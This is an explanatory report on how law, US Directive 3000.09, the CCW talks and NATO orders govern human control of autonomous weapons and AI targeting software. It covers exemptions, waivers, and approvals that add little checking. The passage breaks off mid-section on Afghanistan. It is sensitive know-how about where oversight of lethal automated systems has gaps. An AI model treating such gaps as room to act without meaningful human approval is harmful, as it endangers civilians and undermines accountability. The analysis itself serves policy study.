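# Written rules and actual practice in human control of lethal force by autonomous and AI-assisted weapons

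## What the law of war requires, and how practice can depart from it

Armed forces govern killing in war through written rules on who may decide to attack, what that person must check beforehand and who examines the result afterwards. The most general of these rules belong to the law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), a body of treaties and custom that binds every side in an armed conflict. National policies and military orders add further requirements. All of these rules apply to weapons that pick their own targets and to software that proposes targets to an officer, just as they apply to rifles.

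A written rule is a requirement in law, policy, rules of engagement or a unit's standing orders. Enforced practice is what units do, given what their superiors check, reward, tolerate and punish. Practice can be stricter or looser than the written rules. Soldiers may hold fire when the rules would let them shoot, because they expect an investigation if a civilian dies. Officers may perform every required check, but so quickly that the checks stop nothing. The evidence comes from nine cases, dating from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, to 2026, when a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

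### The attacker's duties

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed treaty rules on attacks. Article 51 protects civilians from attack, and Article 57 lists the precautions attackers must take to spare them.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those not aimed at a specific military objective.

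Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It bans an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what was expected at the time of the decision, so the number of civilians actually killed does not by itself determine whether a strike was lawful. The protocol sets no number or ratio for "excessive", so much depends on the judgement of the person deciding.

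Feasible precautions are the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. An air defence crew with seconds to act can do less than a planning staff with three days, so Article 57 requires different precautions from each.

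The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this law, gives the example of a civilian bus in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The bus carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. While the soldiers ride in it, the bus is a military objective because of its use. Suppose an observer reports it in the morning and the soldiers get off at noon. An attacker who relies on that report in the afternoon will hit a civilian vehicle, even though the report was accurate when it was made. The attacker therefore has to verify the target again close to the moment of the attack. If soldiers and civilians are sharing the bus, the attacker also has to weigh proportionality.

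This is much less of a problem with a tank, because its military character doesn't change over the course of a day. Lawyers call such objects military objectives "by nature", and the ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to these targets.

Some of the states in the nine cases have not joined the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has done neither. Both accept the core duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as customary law but dispute some of the protocol's details.

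### From the treaty to the unit's orders

Most soldiers apply Article 57 through national policy (such as the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons), rules of engagement and unit orders, rather than working directly from the treaty. Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when and how they may use force. Unit orders add details such as which officer can approve a strike, how many sources must confirm a target, and how long someone must watch a building first.

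In a hypothetical case, an enemy commander is in a house and a family is next door. The law permits an attack on the house if the expected harm to the family is not excessive. National policy might require a formal estimate of that harm. The rules of engagement might reserve the decision for a general if the estimate is above zero, and the unit's standing order might require an hour of aerial observation before the attack. Each of these requirements narrows what the law allows.

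A commander can set stricter limits than the law of war does but cannot authorize anything it prohibits, because the law binds both the state and its soldiers. A soldier who shoots prisoners on orders still commits a crime, and so does the officer who gave the order. Governments have many reasons beyond the law to set stricter limits, such as keeping the support of the local population or an ally, or preventing a small war from growing.

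Breaking the rules of engagement is therefore not the same as breaking the law. A pilot can violate a strict order and still act lawfully. An attack that complies with the rules of engagement is still unlawful if the crew had a feasible way to verify the target and did not use it.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Military writers sort weapons by the part a person plays at the moment of attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or is in a position to stop it. As Outlook India (2026) points out, these are working labels rather than agreed legal categories, and the real degree of control depends on how a force deploys the system and whether the operator has a chance to step in. For example, a supervisor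 who has three seconds between target selection and launch is nominally on the loop but may have little real control.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It compares what its sensors pick up (heat, shape, speed, movement) with a target profile that people set in advance. The person who switches it on may not know which object it will hit, or when or where. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), and many military drones are not autonomous weapons. A drone that steers itself through jamming but relies on its operator to choose the target remains under human control in the relevant sense.

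A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack with a person. It has no weapon attached. It might compare phone records with drone footage and produce a list of addresses. In the approval step, an officer accepts or rejects each one. On paper, this satisfies any rule that requires a human to decide.

### How a person can approve and add little

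A rule that requires only that a human make the final decision does not specify how long that person has to decide, what information he or she can see, or what happens to an officer who keeps refusing to approve attacks.

Suppose software lists 100 houses as enemy positions, and 10 of them are not. If an officer approves all 100, 10 of the strikes will be wrong, the same number as if a weapon had worked through the list by itself. If the officer catches 6 of the errors, 4 strikes will be wrong. The number of wrong strikes is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of proposed targets, e is the share that is wrong, and c is the share of those errors that the officer catches. The officer complies with the rule equally well whether c is 0 or 0.9.

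Time affects c, but the source of the officer's information may matter more. An officer who sees only the data the software used has little basis for disagreeing with it, however long he looks. A fresh drone image or a call to someone near the building could contradict the list. Pressure from commanders also affects c if they count approved targets and ask about rejected ones, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

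Relying on a system's output without rechecking it can be reasonable, just as a doctor who accepts a laboratory result without repeating the test is not negligent. If e is very small, a low c does little damage. A short approval may also follow hours of checking by other people, in which case an outsider can learn almost nothing from timing it. Even an approver who catches no errors leaves a name on the decision, which may make everyone earlier in the chain more careful. But these arguments hold only if someone has measured the error rate under the conditions in which the unit fights, and if the earlier checks took place.

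### Comparing a rule with its practice

Each of the nine cases covers the written rule, how people carried out the step, the review afterwards and the consequences for those involved.

Evidence of the written rules comes from treaties, published policies and orders. Governments usually classify rules of engagement because an enemy who knew when a crew would hold fire could exploit that knowledge. Outsiders mostly learn what the rules contain from censored releases, leaks or inquiry findings, often years later and only in part.

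The best evidence of how the step was carried out is a record made at the time, such as a system log, a radio recording or cockpit video. A log can show when an officer pressed "approve", but not whether the officer had looked at the picture. Witnesses can provide that information, but those who talk to journalists often do so anonymously, and any of them may have reasons to defend themselves or blame someone else.

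Reviews of attacks produce inquiry reports, which can be detailed and frank, but in most cases the force that carried out the attack also investigated it and chose what to publish. Evidence of consequences is more scattered, and includes court records, reprimands, promotions, payments to families and rewritten orders. A force that announces no punishment may still have disciplined its members, since some forces do so without announcing it.

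Casualty counts are relevant to every case, but a military estimate from aerial video and a count from hospital lists can differ widely for the same strike. Even an exact count would not show whether the attack was proportionate, because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected.

Secrecy hides practice as well as orders. A News observes that public information often does not establish how far a human took part in a given attack. Outsiders also rarely see the targets that approvers rejected or the errors they caught in time, so nobody outside the force can work out c for a real unit. The cases that become public are mostly those in which something went badly wrong and a leak, lawsuit or inquiry followed. They can show how a rule fails, but not reliably how often. Because the public record is incomplete, documented findings, allegations and official denials need to be kept separate,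 even where one seems much more likely to be true.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States agree that the general law of war applies to them, but have argued since 2014 about whether to add to it. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) notes that one country can therefore block any new measure.

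At the review conference of December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were the main states that blocked those negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The American delegation instead proposed two years of work on a code of conduct, but found little support. In 2023 the members gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) the narrower job of drafting "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether that instrument would be a treaty or something weaker.

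The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The non-binding text describes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them and sets out related prohibitions. It requires human judgement and control, and gives some detail on how people are to exercise them. It also includes measures on reducing risk during a weapon's life and on responsibility and accountability.

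The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, defined a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This definition determines which systems the rest of the text covers. The chair's version, as quoted by Sari (2026), specifies intervention by "a human operating the system". Shortly before adoption, the chair explained his reading of the paragraph, which is recorded in a United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also said that attackers who pick out one particular enemy formation beforehand have determined the group of targets themselves, but if they give the system a class of objects and it determines which of them to strike, it still meets the definition.

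That wording does not cover software that only proposes targets, however little its user checks them. The most detailed text that states have agreed on autonomous weapons therefore does not cover the approval step in a decision-support system, although the duty to verify targets under general law still applies to that step.

The text got shorter as delegations worked toward consensus. The day before adoption, the chair dropped a whole paragraph. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text also lost its references to design and development, its ethical considerations,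 and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". It attributes the weakening to Russia and the United States, among others. Weeks earlier, the ICRC had called the paragraph with those four requirements essential. The chair's summary does mention a weaker idea, that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

States can agree on a text and still disagree about its legal force. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said it joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has. In the same United Nations record, its delegate added that human judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

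Russia holds that existing law is enough. Its delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that human control is important, and that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

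Supporters of a treaty answer that general law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and people, and a machine cannot bear duties. In den Bosch described this view to Reuters in March (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, The Straits Times). Austria, one of the most active supporters, called the September text well below its expectations but a solid basis for negotiation. The ICRC wants a binding instrument that adds two rules to the elements. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict targets to objectives that are military by nature. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. Compliance with either rule would be easier to check than compliance with a requirement for "human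 judgement", because an inspector can read a target profile, while deciding whether an officer exercised judgement raises the problems of evidence described above.

The question went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026), and seven states led by Brazil and Austria formally proposed treaty negotiations. About 100 countries backed binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international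 'killer robots' pact*.

Under the compromise, the expert group will work on an instrument until 2028 and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

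The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. Supporters could also leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out. In den Bosch had named such a breakaway as a risk if the Geneva talks failed. For at least the next two years, the details of human control remain a matter for national policy.

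## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its senior review

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on the subject. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023.

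The directive requires designs that leave room for human judgment. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people, including senior American officers, have believed that it does. It also requires a small group of top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a further update by early September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

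### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

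Judgment in this sense covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't require working the controls, so a person can make all of these decisions before launch. Suppose a commander checks that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, then releases a weapon there with a two-hour limit. The commander has exercised judgment even though the weapon picks the ship. Whether the level of judgment was appropriate depends on how good the check was and how much could change in two hours.

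According to the full text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the machine is doing and how to switch functions off. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum amount of information, and it does not rule out weapons that attack without anyone approving the particular target.

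In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar that April about lethal attacks on people. Allen calls Pelini "simply wrong" and points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. He finds the mistake remarkable because the directive permits some of the defences that Pelini's office worked on and exempts them from senior review.

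If the officers who specify weapons wrongly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons, they may leave out functions it allows, making practice stricter than the directive. Allen doesn't identify a weapon that the army redesigned or dropped for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect would also disappear as soon as someone corrected the officers.

### Which weapons need the review

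Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The chair of the Geneva talks made much the same distinction in 2026.

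A hypothetical drone that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous if its operator picks out a column on a road and the drone chooses the order in which to hit the vehicles. It is autonomous, and needs the review, if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a given model within a valley. Adding a supervisor who can abort the attack (a human on the loop) doesn't change that, because the drone still selects its own targets. A drone with both modes also needs the review.

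Allen cites the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, as an example of an autonomous weapon that needs no machine learning. It can circle for up to nine hours until it detects a radar signal that matches its stored library, then dives at the source.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, and one that fits the description well when fired at a lone warship may not fit it when fired into a crowded shipping lane.

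The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It covers target-finding functions built into a weapon, but most likely not standalone software that only lists targets for an officer.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Before the 2023 revision, Allen had asked whether developers would need fresh approval every time they retrained a machine-learning model on new data, which might make the process unworkable. He suggested that reviewers instead assess the retraining method and specify which new features would require another review. The 2023 text in effect exempts minor updates, but somebody still has to decide when a change is substantial.

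### Three signatures, twice

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so at the second.

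Before development, the officials look mainly at designs and plans. They have seven points to verify, among them that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the intended time and area;
- its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must check another seven requirements, and at this stage they need results. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. Operators need adequate training, someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete. A working group of staff from the offices involved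 advises the officials and helps programme managers find out whether they need approval.

For major programmes, formal development begins at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B. The review does not cover the laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments that come before that, as Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, confirmed in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the military acquired it, so a prototype sent into combat counts as fielded.

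The officials approve a type of weapon rather than individual attacks. Commanders and crews then decide when to use it, under the law of war and their rules of engagement. They may use it years after the approval and in conditions the tests did not include.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are autonomous systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers. The other two exemptions cover autonomous weapons used for defence.

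One of these covers weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for this purpose. The other covers weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. In both cases an operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

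Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision had widened the exemption for bases to include "networked defense", in which the weapon and the base are in different places. According to the outlet, such a weapon could still fire if its remote supervisor lost contact. The directive's definition partly supports that reading, because it depends on whether the weapon is designed to let operators intervene, and a broken link does not change the design. But the supervisor could not intervene while the link was down.

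Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, saw a larger loophole in the exemption for defending unmanned vehicles. A drone in enemy territory could need defending against almost anything, so the exemption might allow a wide range of attacks. Limiting it to equipment targets protects people less than it seems to, because an attack on a tank can kill its crew.

An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon must still go through testing and legal review, and its design must still allow appropriate human judgment. Department guidance must also require that the decision that a weapon is exempt be recorded before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use the weapon outside its exemption.

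If a weapon needs the senior review, any of the four officials who take part may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. As worded, the waiver covers the approvals and the checks attached to them, but the general duties on human judgment, testing and the law of war still apply.

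### Has any weapon gone through it?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Allen wrote in 2022 that no organisation in the Defense Department had tried to get a weapon through the review.

After the revision, the Pentagon stopped saying whether any weapon had gone through the review. An official told campaigners on 30 January 2023 that he could not comment on individual weapons. Horowitz and a spokesperson gave the same answer later that year, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In August 2023 an unnamed senior Pentagon expert told the outlet, "We have started that process," but added that the details were classified. That remark is the only public sign that the review was in use, and it does not show how many weapons were involved or what the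 officials decided.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2019 statement could mean either that no programme had met the conditions for a review or that the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. The wording fits both explanations, since a weapon with a waiver is no longer "required" to undergo review.

The public evidence favours the first explanation. The United States had autonomous weapons, and Hicks named Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns as systems the department had worked on for decades. The exemption covers this kind of supervised defence against incoming fire. More ambitious projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experiments in early 2023 and had not reached the first review point. Exemptions and early-stage work could therefore explain the whole statement without any waivers.

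There is no public evidence of a waiver, but this is weak evidence that none was granted, because the department had no specific duty to tell Congress about each one until the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Programme managers may also have avoided designs that would need a review. Scharre said that the 2012 version of the directive had not explained how to start the process or whom to ask. A manager who wanted to stay on schedule had good reason to keep an operator selecting the targets. If that happened often, the review requirement restrained the department without a review ever taking place, though no published record shows how many designs changed in this way.

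### Arguments over the directive

Allen thinks the absence of applicants is perhaps the strongest proof that the review is rigorous. Signatures from such senior people are hard to get, and a proposal must include considerable evidence on each requirement. Horowitz had called the basic approach sound before the revision, and in January 2023 he told reporters that the new text was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. Both men think the directive lets the military develop useful weapons, including defensive ones that dozens of countries already use, while requiring anyone with a riskier proposal to justify it.

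The lack of applicants is weak evidence that the review is rigorous, though. Nobody has used the approval process, so it has not yet rejected a bad weapon, and potential applicants may have stayed away because they were confused.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the 2023 version an inadequate response. They objected that the directive prohibits no weapon, that officials can waive the review, and that the text does not establish what counts as an appropriate level of judgment or who decides. The directive allows weapons that target people if they are approved, and it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Without transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether the department follows its procedure.

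Some of their objections to the new wording are weaker. The revision deleted several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official replied that the change was for technical accuracy and that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The 2023 text still requires protection against unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon. Human Rights Watch also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would exclude unintended harm to civilian infrastructure, but the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which should cover at least the serious cases.

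Much of the disagreement is about the directive's purpose. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Breaking Defense that it is "not a policy of self-restraint", and Horowitz agreed that it bans no particular weapon. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought that programme managers would take clearer steps as permission to go ahead. On paper, the directive sets out a detailed and demanding procedure for catching unreliable weapons, but it does very little to limit which weapons the United States may have. The waiver and the secrecy weaken it for both purposes.

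### Targeting software and the ordinary purchasing rules

Software that recommends targets to a person can reach the military without the senior review, so the ordinary purchasing rules matter more for it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Purdue University researchers Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the documents for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, give a programme office clear enough instructions for AI.

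They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. For comparison, they invented a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the pathway's planning phase in five episodes: obtaining data, designing tests, cybersecurity, managing updates, and human oversight. In each episode they asked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. Explicit support meant a direct instruction, such as a named role, a required document or a point at which someone must decide. Partial support meant relevant guidance that was too general for different offices to apply in the same way.

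The pathway worked reasonably well for frequent software releases and AI testing, but the controls for human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents and not built into the plans and decision points that programme offices work through. Each office therefore interprets the controls for itself. One team might require a screen that shows the evidence behind each recommendation and a working way to reject it, while another might count any operator with an "approve" button as oversight. The core process has no fixed point at which reviewers would reliably notice the difference.

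Lugo and Davis studied documents and did not observe a real programme. A conscientious office could find and follow the supplementary guidance. Their list of principal documents also leaves out Directive 3000.09, whose rules on controls and training would apply if the software were part of a weapon. The gap they describe is more serious for stand-alone software. The approval step can be the only thing that keeps a system in the "human decides" category, and the purchasing process may never test whether the person at that step can do anything useful.

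### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly demanded information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to report any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The act for 2025 also requires, until the end of 2029, an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. No such report appears to be public.

Under AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09 or any directive that replaces it. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

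Congress will learn of a waiver only after it takes effect, and the committees do not have to publish the notice. The law also does not cover exemptions. If officials interpret "defending" broadly enough, a weapon is exempt, so it needs no waiver and Congress receives no notice.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would put the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it by rewriting its own directive. It would also define what human judgment requires in practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central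 repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Those records could give investigators with access some of the missing evidence on how people carry out the approval step. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and its only outright ban concerns decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's operational test office would do much of the checking, but the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

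The draft was not yet law in October 2026. Another provision of the draft, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, was only in the Senate's version and might not be included in the final act, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Pressure for speed in 2026

Meanwhile the executive branch was trying to get AI and autonomous weapons to the forces faster. In April the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* first made the new text public. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and of a need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide any.

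A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance is stricter than Directive 3000.09, but it describes current practice, which the department could change without amending any rule.

Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum also calls for robust, controllable AI systems that keep lines of accountability clear. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a hurried revision would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding,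 shortened testing or limited human judgment.

A memo on drone defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows how a department can keep a check but change the incentives around it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo leaves the rules on the defences' operational use unchanged. Under the memo, lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. A faster review may be just as careful, and slow paperwork can lead to deaths when drones are attacking a base, but a reviewer with doubts now has more to justify.

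Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leadership set deadlines for that work two months after Hegseth proposed the command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders had written in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military expands. The 2023 directive counts use in combat, but not in exercises, as fielding, so a new autonomous weapon outside the exemptions would need both approvals, or a waiver, before its combat performance could be judged.

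### Limits set by an AI supplier

Companies that sell AI to the military can write their own limits into contracts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for terms barring the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

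Directive 3000.09 helps explain why the contract terms mattered. It permits fully autonomous weapons after review, exemption or waiver, so Anthropic's condition on weapons would have prohibited something US policy allows. If the policy had required a human in the loop, the condition would largely have repeated it.

There is a reasonable case for such a limit. The developer may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and a contract can set a more specific standard than "appropriate". The case against it is that elected governments, not companies, are accountable for military policy. Forces with several suppliers could also face different rules for each product, and commanders need to know that a system will keep working during a war.

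According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the June memorandum directs agencies to use contract clauses that prevent any company from blocking the use of an AI system, disabling it or materially modifying it. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy.

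## Rules stricter than the law: Afghanistan, 2009–2010

NATO commanders in Afghanistan issued orders that were much stricter than the law of war. The orders governed individual decisions to bomb a house, whereas Directive 3000.09 governs which weapons a force may build and field. People chose every target, and the weapons were ordinary bombs and artillery. Commanders enforced the orders, and some units became more cautious than the orders required. The United Nations counted the dead before and after the orders were issued.

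On 4 May 2009, American aircraft bombed Taliban positions during a long firefight in Farah province, and a B-1B bomber carried out the last three strikes after sunset. Investigators from US Central Command (2009), the headquarters for American forces in the region, found that those three strikes complied with the law of war but not with all of the stricter directive then in force. They thought the failure to follow the directive fully had probably led to civilian deaths. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) recorded 64 civilians killed in the incident in its *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010).

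### The July 2009 directive

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led coalition, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), in June 2009. On 2 July he issued a tactical directive, an order on how troops should use force. The ICRC's teaching case *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* contains the released parts. Troops could use bombs and artillery against residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions", which remain secret. They could not fire on a mosque or a historical site except in self-defence, and Afghan forces were to carry out any entry into a home. Commanders could still protect their troops if no other option would effectively counter a threat.

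If five Taliban fighters shoot at a patrol from a farmhouse and a family may be inside, the law of war may allow the patrol's commander to call in a strike. Under McChrystal's directive, the commander also had to consider whether the patrol could leave. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), a report by the military's own press service, gives the example of troops breaking contact and waiting for the enemy to come out. Before the directive was released, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the aim was to reserve close air support, meaning strikes near friendly troops, for forces in imminent danger of being overrun.

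McChrystal's reasons were mainly strategic. He thought the coalition would lose the war if it lost the population's support, and that civilian deaths were reducing that support. He accepted that restraint put his troops at risk, but argued that an alienated population would put them at far greater risk.

The directive revised an earlier version, which NATO (2009) had presented in January as a key step towards avoiding civilian casualties. The new version may have changed little for some pilots. In AINonline's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009), Royal Air Force commanders described it as bringing the coalition into line with their own stricter, long-standing procedures, under which a pilot in doubt did not release the weapon.

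### Reporting, investigation and command attention

The directive left much to judgement. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation, and he expected leaders to explain his intent to everyone, down to the most junior soldier. To check whether troops followed that intent, headquarters needed to know what happened after they fired.

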